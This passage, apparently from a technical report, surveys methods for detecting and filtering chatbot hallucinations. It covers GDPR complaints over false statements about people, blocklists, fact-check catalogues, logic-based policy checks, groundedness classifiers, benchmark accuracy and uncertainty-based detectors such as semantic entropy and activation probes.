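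There is some evidence that web search reduces hallucinations. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5-Thinking, a model released in 2025, had a hallucination rate of 3.7% on biographical summaries without web access and 1.0% with it. Those tests covered notable people, about whom the web has plenty of accurate material. A search for a private person may return nothing, or results about someone else with the same name.

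### Blocking personal data or correcting it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. noyb, an Austrian non-profit that brings privacy cases, has filed two complaints against OpenAI that in effect raise the question of whether hiding a false statement is enough to comply.

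noyb filed the first complaint with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024 (noyb, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, 2024). The complaint did not name the complainant, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI told him it could not stop this. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI said it could only block data on certain prompts.

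A wrong birth date is especially hard to handle with a blocklist. Blocking Schrems's name would hide everything true about him along with the wrong date, and if the filter blocked only that date, the model could still generate another wrong one.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, who asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely described him as convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder a third, and sentenced to 21 years. It also correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb (2025) then asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, to restrict the processing of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

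A blocklist could not have prevented ChatGPT's false murder story about Holmen. Nobody had complained about false claims about him until he typed in his own name, so there was no reason to list him. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, as noyb acknowledges. But noyb argues that the false data may remain inside the model, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds as well as data it shows.

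The dispute is partly about whether the model contains anything to correct. The Canadian regulators accepted that ChatGPT doesn't draw its answers from a database of facts that OpenAI could edit. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks describe such statements as newly generated content, not copies of false training data, and ask whether all of them count as personal data. If the murder story exists only when the model writes it, suppressing the output removes most of what could harm Holmen. But noyb has a practical point, because the model's tendency to write the story can remain after the filter is gone, and in 2024 ChatGPT's name filter did not cover the API. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the Holmen complaint.

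### Lists of queries and sources

An operator can also act on the question before the model answers. Google did this with AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. In May 2024, the summaries recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza and eating a small rock every day. They took the first suggestion from an old joke on the forum Reddit and the second from a satirical article.

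Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, described the company's response in a blog post at the end of that month. Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited its use of satire, and limited forum posts and other user-generated content where they could lead to misleading advice. It also added restrictions on which queries trigger a summary, with further refinements for health. It already aimed to show no summaries for hard news. Reid did not publish a list of affected queries or sources, so outsiders can't tell how much of this relies on fixed lists and how much on classifiers.

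When Google withholds a summary, the user loses any correct answer it would have contained but still gets the ordinary search results. A false block therefore harms the user much less than ChatGPT's error message did. Google has not published how many good summaries it lost this way. Reid reported that summaries violated Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, but this is not an error rate, since a summary can be false without breaking a content policy.

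Removing summaries for individual queries is less reliable. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that Google's health summaries contained misleading information, including normal ranges for liver blood tests that didn't account for a patient's age or sex. Google then stopped showing summaries for two questions about those ranges, but the newspaper found that slightly different wordings still produced them. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, welcomed the removal but objected that turning off single results didn't address the wider problem with health summaries. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that many were not inaccurate.

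Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a public list of frequently discussed sources, with an assessment of each and links to the arguments behind it. A source normally gets an entry after at least two substantial discussions of its reliability, or one formal request for comment. A new discussion can change the assessment, and the list marks assessments that are several years old as possibly out of date.

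The grades have different consequences. An editor cannot save an edit that adds a link to a blacklisted site, although an administrator can approve an exception for a particular page. Adding a deprecated source triggers a warning that the editor can override. The list's guidance is against most uses of a "generally unreliable" source, but other editors have to enforce it. Where editors have reached no consensus on a source, they judge it by context. Even a "generally reliable" source can be wrong for a particular claim.

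Wikipedia usually blacklists sites because people have spammed links to them, not simply because the sites publish falsehoods. Adding a link to the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper that editors deprecated in 2017 over poor fact-checking and fabrication, triggers only the warning. Wikipedia thus reserves automatic blocking mainly for abuse that is easy to establish, and lets people decide when a poor source is still acceptable, for instance as evidence of what it published.

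The operator of a language model could use such a list to exclude weak sources from search results. It would not have helped Turley, because the invented article about him was attributed to the *Washington Post*, which Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable. Such lists rate publishers, so any fabrication attributed to a respected publisher gets through. No published test appears to measure how many confabulations a list like Wikipedia's would stop, or how many true statements would be lost with the excluded sources.

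### Catalogues of false claims and telltale phrases

Fact-checkers can list the false claim itself. Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings and related data, record false claims spreading online, along with evidence against each claim and search terms for finding it. NewsGuard licenses this catalogue to AI companies and others. A claim is listed only if an analyst notices it and finds enough evidence to call it false. A story like the one about Holmen, which ChatGPT showed to one man, would not normally reach an analyst.

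Claims are harder to match than names. A claim can be worded in many ways, and a correction uses many of the same words as the falsehood. A keyword filter for "the vaccine contains a tracking chip" would also block "There is no evidence that the vaccine contains a tracking chip." To tell the two apart, the filter needs a learned model that judges whether a passage asserts the claim, so the matching has its own error rate even though the catalogue is a fixed list.

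In an August 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on ten false claims from its catalogue, using a neutral question, a leading question and a manipulative prompt for each claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the earlier, lower figure may partly reflect refusals rather than better knowledge.

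These figures show that chatbots repeat known falsehoods, but they don't measure how well the catalogue works as a filter. Measuring that would require taking a sample of ordinary chatbot answers and counting the falsehoods the catalogue caught, the falsehoods it missed and the true answers it flagged. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, and the chatbots it tested have since changed.

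Phrase lists are easier to apply. For example, the Problematic Paper Screener, built by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches scientific papers for "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" in place of "artificial intelligence". These usually come from software that swaps words for synonyms to disguise copying. Researchers add a phrase after finding it in suspect papers, and people examine the papers the screener flags.

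One such phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", refers to no known technique. It seems to have come from old papers in which scanning software joined words across two columns, and perhaps also from a translation error in Persian. Language models later learned to reproduce it. When readers questioned the phrase in one Elsevier journal, the publisher first defended it as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, and later issued a correction. Even a phrase this odd required someone to judge whether it was an error. The phrase is also weak evidence about the rest of a paper, so it is better to flag the paper than to reject it automatically.

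### Checks on format, range and arithmetic

Some rules test whether an output has an impossible form, contains an impossible value or contradicts itself. They need no list of past errors, so they can catch a confabulation that has never appeared before.

The digits of a book's 13-digit ISBN, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, must add up to a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7 the total is 100, so the number is well formed. If a model changes the last digit to 4, the total is 97 and the number fails. Only one of the ten possible last digits works, so the check would catch about 90% of ISBNs invented with random digits. It can't catch a real book's ISBN attached to an invented title. It also flags some genuine books, because publishers occasionally print a faulty ISBN.

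Arithmetic can expose invented data. Suppose a paper reports an average of 5.19 from 28 people who answered a question on a whole-number scale. The total of their answers must be a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible. The psychologists Nick Brown and James Heathers call this check the GRIM test. When they applied it in 2017 to 71 suitable psychology papers, about half contained at least one impossible average. Those papers appeared before language models were in common use, so a failed test shows that something is wrong, but not that a model invented the data. Typing errors and unreported missing answers can also produce impossible averages.

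Range checks vary more in quality, because someone has to decide where the range ends. A rule that a percentage of a group can't exceed 100 is safe because it follows from the meaning of the words. A rule that a person's age can't exceed 120 only summarises what is usual, and it would reject the true statement that Jeanne Calment died at 122. Only the first kind of rule can support automatic blocking without a list of exceptions, and even then the software has to read the text correctly. A filter that treats every percentage as a share of a group would block a correct statement that a price rose by 150%.

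None of these checks detects a plausible falsehood. An invented average of 5.18 passes the GRIM test, and a wrong but plausible birth year passes any reasonable range check. The checks can therefore have very high precision as error detectors and still catch only a small share of confabulations.

### A rulebook turned into logic

An organisation's own rules offer more to check against. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, introduced above as a component that reports contradictions without blocking, test a chatbot's answers against such a rulebook. Consider a shop with the following refund policy:

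*We refund an unused item within 30 days of delivery. We refund a faulty item within 365 days of delivery. We give no other refunds.*

First, a language model turns the document into variables and formal rules. This policy needs four variables: the number of days since delivery, whether the item is unused, whether it is faulty, and whether a refund is due. The main rule is:

refund ⇔ (unused AND days ≤ 30) OR (faulty AND days ≤ 365)

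The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if". Under a second rule, the number of days can't be negative. The customer can inspect and edit the rules and each variable's plain-language description, and test them on sample questions before use.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models then translate the exchange into the same variables. Suppose a shopper writes that her coat arrived 45 days ago, is unworn and has no defects, and the chatbot tells her she can have a refund. The translation separates the premises (days = 45, unused = true, faulty = false) from the claim (refund = true).

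Finally, a program called a solver tests whether any set of values can satisfy the rules, the premises and the claim together, then repeats the test with the opposite of the claim. Here 45 is more than 30 and the coat isn't faulty, so the rule doesn't allow a refund. The claim contradicts the rules and premises but its opposite doesn't, so the verdict is "invalid".

The two tests have four possible combinations. In each example below, the chatbot has promised a refund on an unworn coat.

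| What the shopper reports | Can the claim be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered 20 days ago | Yes | No | Valid |
| Delivered 45 days ago, no defects | No | Yes | Invalid |
| Delivered 45 days ago, defects not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| Delivered "minus 3" days ago | No | No | Impossible |

"Satisfiable" means that the answer is right under some conditions and wrong under others. In the third row, the refund depends on whether the coat is faulty. Blocking every satisfiable answer will stop many that only omit a condition, but allowing them all will let through promises the shop doesn't have to keep, so it is usually better to ask the shopper about defects.

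The solver's verdict is exact given these rules and premises, but language models produce both, and the solver can't detect mistakes in either.

Suppose a shopper ordered a coat 32 days ago and received it 28 days ago. She mentions both dates and says the coat is unworn and has no defects, and the chatbot correctly promises a refund. If the translation sets days to 32, the solver will prove that no refund is due, and an operator who blocks on that verdict will suppress a correct answer. An error in the formal version of the policy can have the opposite effect. If the first step leaves out "We give no other refunds", the rules cover when a refund is due but not when it isn't. The false promise to the shopper with the 45-day-old coat then gets the verdict "satisfiable" instead of "invalid".

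Amazon's main safeguard is to translate each exchange several times and compare the results. If too few translations agree, the service reports the exchange as ambiguous and gives no firm verdict. This catches errors that vary between translations. It is less useful when a variable's description is unclear, because the models may all misread it in the same way. If the description says only "number of days", for example, they may all count from the order date.

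When Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test answers were wrong. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, a filter that passes every answer is 98% accurate.

Later that year, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported soundness above 99% for a system that compares repeated translations in this way (*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, 2025). Soundness here means that the system very rarely certified a statement as "valid" when it did not follow from the policy. The paper uses "false positive" for a bad answer that gets approved, the reverse of its meaning in the sections above.

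High soundness is therefore a better reason to release certified answers without review than to block the others. A system could certify only one correct answer in ten and still have soundness above 99%. To justify automatically blocking answers judged "invalid", an operator would need to know how often the system gives that verdict to correct answers from the operator's own chatbot, under its own policy.

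## Classifiers that compare an answer with its source

A logic solver can only test statements that fit its variables. If the shop's chatbot promises to collect the coat from the shopper's door, none of the four variables in the refund policy covers this, so the solver can't test it. A groundedness classifier, such as Amazon's grounding check, can compare the promise with the policy and find no support for it. The main argument for such classifiers is that nobody has to foresee the error or how the chatbot will word it.

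The classifier needs a source, unlike detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in the model itself. Many chatbots already have one because they answer from documents that the system retrieves first, such as help pages or search results. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### From training pairs to a verdict

Developers train a groundedness classifier on labeled pairs of a source and a claim. The usual labels are "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned". If a hotel's web page gives the pool's closing time as 9 p.m. and has no information about parking, "the pool closes at 9 p.m." is supported, "the pool closes at midnight" is contradicted and "parking is free" is not mentioned. Many classifiers merge the last two labels into "unsupported".

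The training pairs have to be difficult, because a claim next to an unrelated document is too easy to reject. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a classifier of the same name, describes generating such pairs with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The developers split a human-written claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish it only in combination. For "the café is older than the museum", one sentence might date the café to 1998 and the other the museum to 2003. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all of these sentences, which forms a supported pair with the original claim.

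GPT-4 then rewrote the document without one of the sentences, such as the one giving the museum's date. This produced a second pair with the same claim and a very similar text that no longer supported it. A classifier can't tell the two pairs apart by topic or shared vocabulary, so it has to learn to check each fact. A second method started from human-written documents and removed one sentence at a time. The developers trained their best model on about 14,000 of these pairs and 21,000 from an older public collection.

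In use, the system splits an answer into claims and scores each one. Suppose the hotel's page reads:

*Check-in begins at 3 p.m. The pool is open from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. Breakfast ends at 10 a.m.*

The chatbot tells a guest, "You can check in from 3 p.m. and swim until 9 p.m., and parking is free." With a threshold of 0.5, the results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Claim | Support score | Verdict |
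|---|---|---|
| Guests can check in from 3 p.m. | 0.98 | Passes |
| The pool is open until 9 p.m. | 0.94 | Passes |
| Parking is free | 0.07 | Fails |

The system then has to turn three scores into one verdict. Averaging them gives 0.66, which would let the answer through. The stricter and more common rule uses the lowest score, 0.07, and fails the whole answer because of one unsupported claim.

Under the strict rule, a small error rate per claim becomes a large error rate for long answers. Suppose a classifier wrongly fails 3% of supported claims, independently. A correct answer with three claims then fails about 9% of the time, and one with 30 claims fails about 60% of the time. Thirty claims is not unusual, since the 110-to-150-word biographies in one test set contain 26 to 41 facts each.

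Splitting a long answer into sentences before checking it seems to help, but splitting the sentences further may not. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that checking claims separately worked better than checking the whole answer in one pass, especially for locating the error. *MiniCheck* found that splitting sentences into single facts multiplied the cost by two to four without reliably improving accuracy.

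### Small models, fine-tuned judges and token detectors

MiniCheck and HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) are small entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. HHEM comes from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, whereas large chatbots have many billions. HHEM normally gives a single score for the whole answer.

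Small models are cheap to run. At 2024 prices, MiniCheck's developers spent $0.24 to check 13,000 claims with their best version and $107 to check them with GPT-4. The claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten test sets that they assembled. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7% and GPT-4's was 75.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a detector catches and the share of supported claims that it passes, so random guessing scores 50%.

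Lynx is a fine-tuned judge that the AI-testing company Patronus AI released in 2024. Patronus further trained Llama 3, a general language model from Meta, to read a question, a source and an answer, write out its reasoning and end with "pass" or "fail". A reviewer can examine the reasoning, but a model of this size costs more to run and takes longer than HHEM. The comparisons below do not include Lynx.

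A token-level detector labels every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer as supported or unsupported. LettuceDetect, the best-known example, was trained on responses in which people had marked the unsupported words. It would mark only "parking is free" in the hotel answer. An application can then highlight or remove those words instead of withholding the whole answer. The detector doesn't show which part of the source led to each label.

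### HaluGate, from question to warning

HaluGate combines several small classifiers into one filter. It comes from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, and works as follows:

1. Before the chatbot answers, a classifier decides whether the question calls for a factual check. A request for a poem skips the later steps, which saves time and prevents false alarms about "unsupported" lines of verse. vLLM reports 96.4% accuracy for this step.
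2. The system collects whatever the chatbot's tools returned, such as a database record, and uses it as the source.
3. A token-level detector modelled on LettuceDetect scores each token of the answer. The system keeps those that score above 0.8 for being unsupported and joins neighbouring ones into phrases.
4. A second model compares each of these phrases with the source. If it finds that the source supports the phrase, the system drops the flag. Otherwise the model labels the phrase as a contradiction or as something the source doesn't settle.
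5. The operator's settings determine what happens next. HaluGate can attach a warning for other software to read, put a warning in the answer, block the answer or just log the result.

In vLLM's example, a tool returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates (1887–1889) and height (330 metres), but the chatbot says it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. The detector marks both figures, and the second model labels them contradictions. The whole check typically adds 76 milliseconds, and 162 in slow cases, so a chatbot could run it on every factual answer.

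The token-level detector alone had an F1 score of 59%. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. According to vLLM, the detector missed nearly half of the confabulations, and a third of its flags were false. A recall of 53% and a precision of 67% would match this description and give an F1 of 59%.

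vLLM added the second model to remove false flags and to explain the remaining ones. It had first tried a single model that sorted tokens into five categories, including contradiction and fabrication, but that model's F1 was only 21.7%.

The second model checks only phrases that the detector has already flagged, so it can't catch anything the detector missed. Even if it removed every false flag and kept every correct one, recall would stay at about 53%, and F1 would be at most about 69%. vLLM's announcement gives no F1 for the two models together. An operator who uses HaluGate to block answers should expect it to let many confabulations through, even if its blocks are accurate.

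### Results on shared test sets

RAGTruth is the most widely used test set for this task. Its test portion has 2,700 responses by older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They are divided equally among summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from structured records. Human annotators marked the words that the source contradicts or doesn't support.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper from the software company FlowX, used RAGTruth to compare fixed rules with judgements of meaning. The rules looked for each value or name in the source, allowing near matches and simple arithmetic. They caught 84% of the confabulated responses, but their precision was 42%, little better than the 35% expected from random flagging. These figures imply that the rules also flagged about 64% of the sound responses.

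FlowX also had two general language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, judge the same responses. Given a random pair of one confabulated and one sound response, these judges ranked the confabulated one as riskier about 84% or 85% of the time, compared with 64% for the rules. This supports the case for comparing meaning instead of matching strings, although both judges are much larger than a classifier like HHEM.

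Yu and colleagues tested smaller detectors on two corrected versions of RAGTruth. RAGTruth++ contains 408 responses that other researchers re-annotated. Yu and colleagues made RAGTruth-Enhance by re-annotating nearly the whole test portion. The table also includes their own system, RT4CHART, which uses a general language model to check each claim first against overlapping passages and then against the full source.

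| Detector | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision | RAGTruth-Enhance: recall | RAGTruth++: precision | RAGTruth++: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM (Vectara's commercial service) | 89% | 61% | 100% | 27% |
| LettuceDetect | 91% | 55% | 92% | 23% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 78% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 66% | 99% | 81% | 98% |

Most of what HHEM and LettuceDetect flag is confabulated, but they miss many confabulations, including about three-quarters of the confabulated responses in RAGTruth++. RT4CHART catches far more but raises more false alarms. The scores may overstate its lead on RAGTruth-Enhance, because its own developers decided the disputed labels there, after a language model had selected which cases to review.

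The high precision partly reflects the large share of confabulated responses in the test. If the new labels raised that share from 35% to about 59%, as Yu and colleagues' overall count implies, HHEM wrongly flagged about 10% of the sound responses, LettuceDetect 8% and RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini 37%. For a chatbot that confabulates in 5% of its responses, the same rates would give a precision of about 24%, 27% and 12%, so at least seven of every ten blocked responses would be sound.

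Many papers report only one combined figure, which makes such a calculation impossible. Godbole and Jia (2025) found in *Verify with Caution* that GPT-4-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy on a set of expert questions but made opposite kinds of errors. GPT-4-turbo caught 53% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 32% of the supported ones. MiniCheck caught roughly two-thirds of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected nearly half of the supported ones. If used to block automatically, GPT-4-turbo would let through more unsupported claims, and MiniCheck would block more supported ones.

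Even precision and recall can mislead if "positive" means "accurate". OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails*, a programming guide, reports 97% precision and 100% recall for a language model that checks customer-service replies sentence by sentence. The guide counts accurate replies as positives, so a filter that passed every reply would also have 100% recall, and the figures don't show how many errors the guardrail caught. GPT-4o wrote both the policies and the conversations for the test, so real customers might be harder to handle.

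Comparing results across papers is harder still. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does not directly compare its results with those of LettuceDetect or MiniCheck, because the systems differ in training data, test conditions and metrics.

### How far human annotators agree

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about the labels. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label summaries by ten language models using four categories. "Consistent" summaries matched the source, and "unwanted" ones contained a clear and unwelcome error. "Benign" summaries added something that was missing from the source but supported by common knowledge or logic. "Questionable" summaries were those on which reasonable people might differ.

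The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.75 on consistent and unwanted summaries, but fell to 0.58 when they added the questionable category and counted benign summaries as consistent. Both figures were measured after a round of discussion, before which agreement in some batches was no better than chance.

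FaithBench consists of summaries chosen because popular detectors disagreed on them. Most of the detectors that Bao and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 58%, close to guessing, but these are hard cases, so the result would be too pessimistic for ordinary answers.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) later got much better results on FaithBench in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* by showing a language model nine other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' marks on each. The model caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones, for a precision of 92%. But it also flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. If an operator considers those summaries acceptable, these flags are false alarms too, and precision falls to 76%. A live chatbot would rarely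 have nine annotated answers to the same question, so this method is more useful for ranking models than for filtering their output.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 test sets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. One summary called a football team "United" where the article had "Red Devils". Both are names for Manchester United, but an annotator who didn't know this would mark the summary as unsupported. In other examples, the label depended on whether "1000" is a fair report of "1000.3".

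After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models. Their method may have favoured the larger models over MiniCheck, since they looked for bad labels only where at least one of four large language models gave a different answer from the original annotators. Still, a perfect detector's answers would have differed from at least 6.7% of the original labels, so a two- or three-point gap between detectors on such a test is weak evidence that one is better.

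Missing labels can distort results even more. In the 408 responses in RAGTruth++, the original annotators had marked 86 unsupported passages, and the second group marked 865. If a detector had found one of the additional passages in a response that the original annotators considered clean, it would have been scored as a false positive. Published false-positive rates on the original RAGTruth may therefore be too high.

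### Correct answers that fail

A classifier can reject a correct answer because the answer is worded differently from the source. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also occur in the source. All five detectors they tested were more likely to reject supported claims when this overlap was low. A chatbot that explains a policy in plain language may therefore trigger more false blocks than one that copies the policy word for word.

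Correct inferences cause similar problems, especially when the evidence is spread across a long document. Many small classifiers can take only a few hundred words at a time, so the system divides the source into sections, scores the claim against each one, and uses the highest score. If page 2 of a contract sets the notice period at 30 days and page 9 doubles it for managers, the claim that a manager must give 60 days' notice is correct, but neither page supports it alone. When Godbole and Jia ran the larger MiniCheck model on long documents section by section, it labeled claims as supported 6% less often.

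True background knowledge can also fail the check, because the source may omit it or even contradict it. The hotel may well offer free parking that its page doesn't mention. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. Judged against that passage, "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination.

Whether blocking such an answer is a mistake depends on what the operator has promised. A groundedness classifier suits a company whose chatbot describes subscription plans much better than it suits a tutor. The tutor does nothing wrong by adding a helpful fact to a textbook passage, but the company may want to withhold anything its documents don't contain, because information from the model's training could be out of date or apply to a different plan.

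### False answers that pass

The same dependence on shared wording makes these classifiers miss errors in text that is mostly copied. Godbole and Jia's detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers that closely followed the source's wording. Changing "may cause drowsiness" to "may not cause drowsiness", for example, reverses the meaning but adds only one word. Readers also have trouble noticing such errors because the rest of the sentence matches the document.

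Misses accumulate over a long answer, as false alarms do. On one set of interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of responses containing at least one such claim by up to 29.8 points.

Other false answers pass even when the classifier makes no mistake. The source may be wrong or out of date. The search step may also retrieve the page of another hotel in the same chain, and the classifier will then approve an accurate description of the wrong hotel. Recall on RAGTruth or FaithBench doesn't account for these failures, because both tests take the source as given. An operator has to test the documents and the search step separately, because even a groundedness score of 0.98 is not evidence that either is reliable.

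## Detectors that read the model's own uncertainty

A groundedness classifier checks an answer against a source document, so it can't help when a chatbot answers only from what it learned in training. Someone who asks what a rare protein does, for example, usually supplies no document, and the chatbot may not search for one. A detector can still look for signs that the model was guessing. It can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, check the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or examine the model's internal activations as it writes.

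These signs describe the model, not the protein. They reveal an error only if the model behaves differently when it is wrong.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in their 2024 paper. It measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Comparing the wording wouldn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. The method has three steps:

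1. The model answers the question ten times, with only the random seed changing. It also gives one answer with very little randomness, and this is the answer to be checked.
2. A language model sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. A formula turns the sizes of the groups into a score.

In the simplest version, p is each group's share of the answers, and the score is:

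semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here Σ is the sum over all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. A fuller version also uses the probabilities the model gave each answer, but it performed about the same.

*LAAF*, a review of accountability for language models (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a clinical question whose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If all ten answers agree, the single group has p = 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

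The score describes the model's uncertainty about the question more than the reliability of any one answer. In the 7-2-1 case, the seven matching answers may well be correct, and a filter that blocks at 0.5 nats would then block a correct answer.

Correct answers can also vary for harmless reasons. Farquhar's team asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Other questions have several right answers. The size of a criminal jury, for instance, depends on the jurisdiction.

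Ten samples also require ten extra generations. Grouping the answers then takes 18 comparisons if they all agree, and up to 90 if they all differ. For a biography, the system has to split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to every question.

### From the 2024 result to current models

Researchers usually score these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while three alternatives scored about 0.69 or 0.70. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now obsolete.

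Later tests of semantic entropy gave conflicting results. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.83 on trivia, 0.76 on biomedical questions and 0.70 on a medical set, each higher than those of the other single methods tested. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol and got much lower scores for semantic entropy, which averaged between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering, depending on the model. They sampled five answers instead of ten, which may explain some of the difference.

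Li's group also tested SelfCheckGPT, a self-consistency check from 2023 that measures whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer. It outperformed semantic entropy on question answering with all four models. But perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, did as well or slightly better and needed only one answer. Repeated sampling is therefore hard to justify for simple questions when the operator can see the model's probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence was generally less reliable than comparing samples.

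The most current test, *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable still. It applied 13 methods to GPT-5.4 and three other models. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven datasets, and was no better than guessing on four of them. Often, all the sampled answers fell into one group. This happened with 39% of the questions that a model got wrong on a set of ambiguous questions, and with 99% on a set of financial summaries.

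Zero is the lowest possible entropy, so any threshold that accepts unanimous answers also accepts these errors. Standard semantic entropy could therefore catch at most 61% of the errors on the first set and 1% on the second.

Part of this failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped answers. They put answers together if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) were similar enough, without testing whether each answer implies the other. Two answers that differ only in the year of a date have very similar embeddings, so they can share a group even though they contradict each other.

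The way developers train chatbots may be another cause. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain, and proposes further training to make the answers more diverse.

Newer versions recover some of the lost performance. One skips the groups and computes entropy from how similar the answers are. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for the standard method. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, it scored only 0.47 and 0.58.

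Combining signals helps more consistently. In Pawar's tests, classifiers trained on both the agreement between answers and the probabilities of individual words ranked first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.82 for the best run of a detector with 31 features, against 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. These classifiers need labeled examples of errors, which the original method did not. Even the best of the 13 methods on each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, scored only 0.67 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4.

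### Probes inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the model is making an error. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token. The list of weights w and the constant b are learned from labeled examples. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

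Probes were often the best detectors in Li's comparison, but their performance varied. SAPLMA, a probe that learns from labeled true and false statements, scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on question answering and between 0.86 and 0.93 on tasks where the model calls software tools, but only between 0.57 and 0.67 on summaries. CCS, another method that reads activations, scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on question answering, so access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks detect errors better than linear probes.

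Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. The company that runs a closed model has that access, but customers using its API normally don't.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Most of these tests use short answers with a single fact. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented people, dates, citations and other entities in answers several paragraphs long. The probes score each token as the model produces it, so a warning can appear before the answer is finished.

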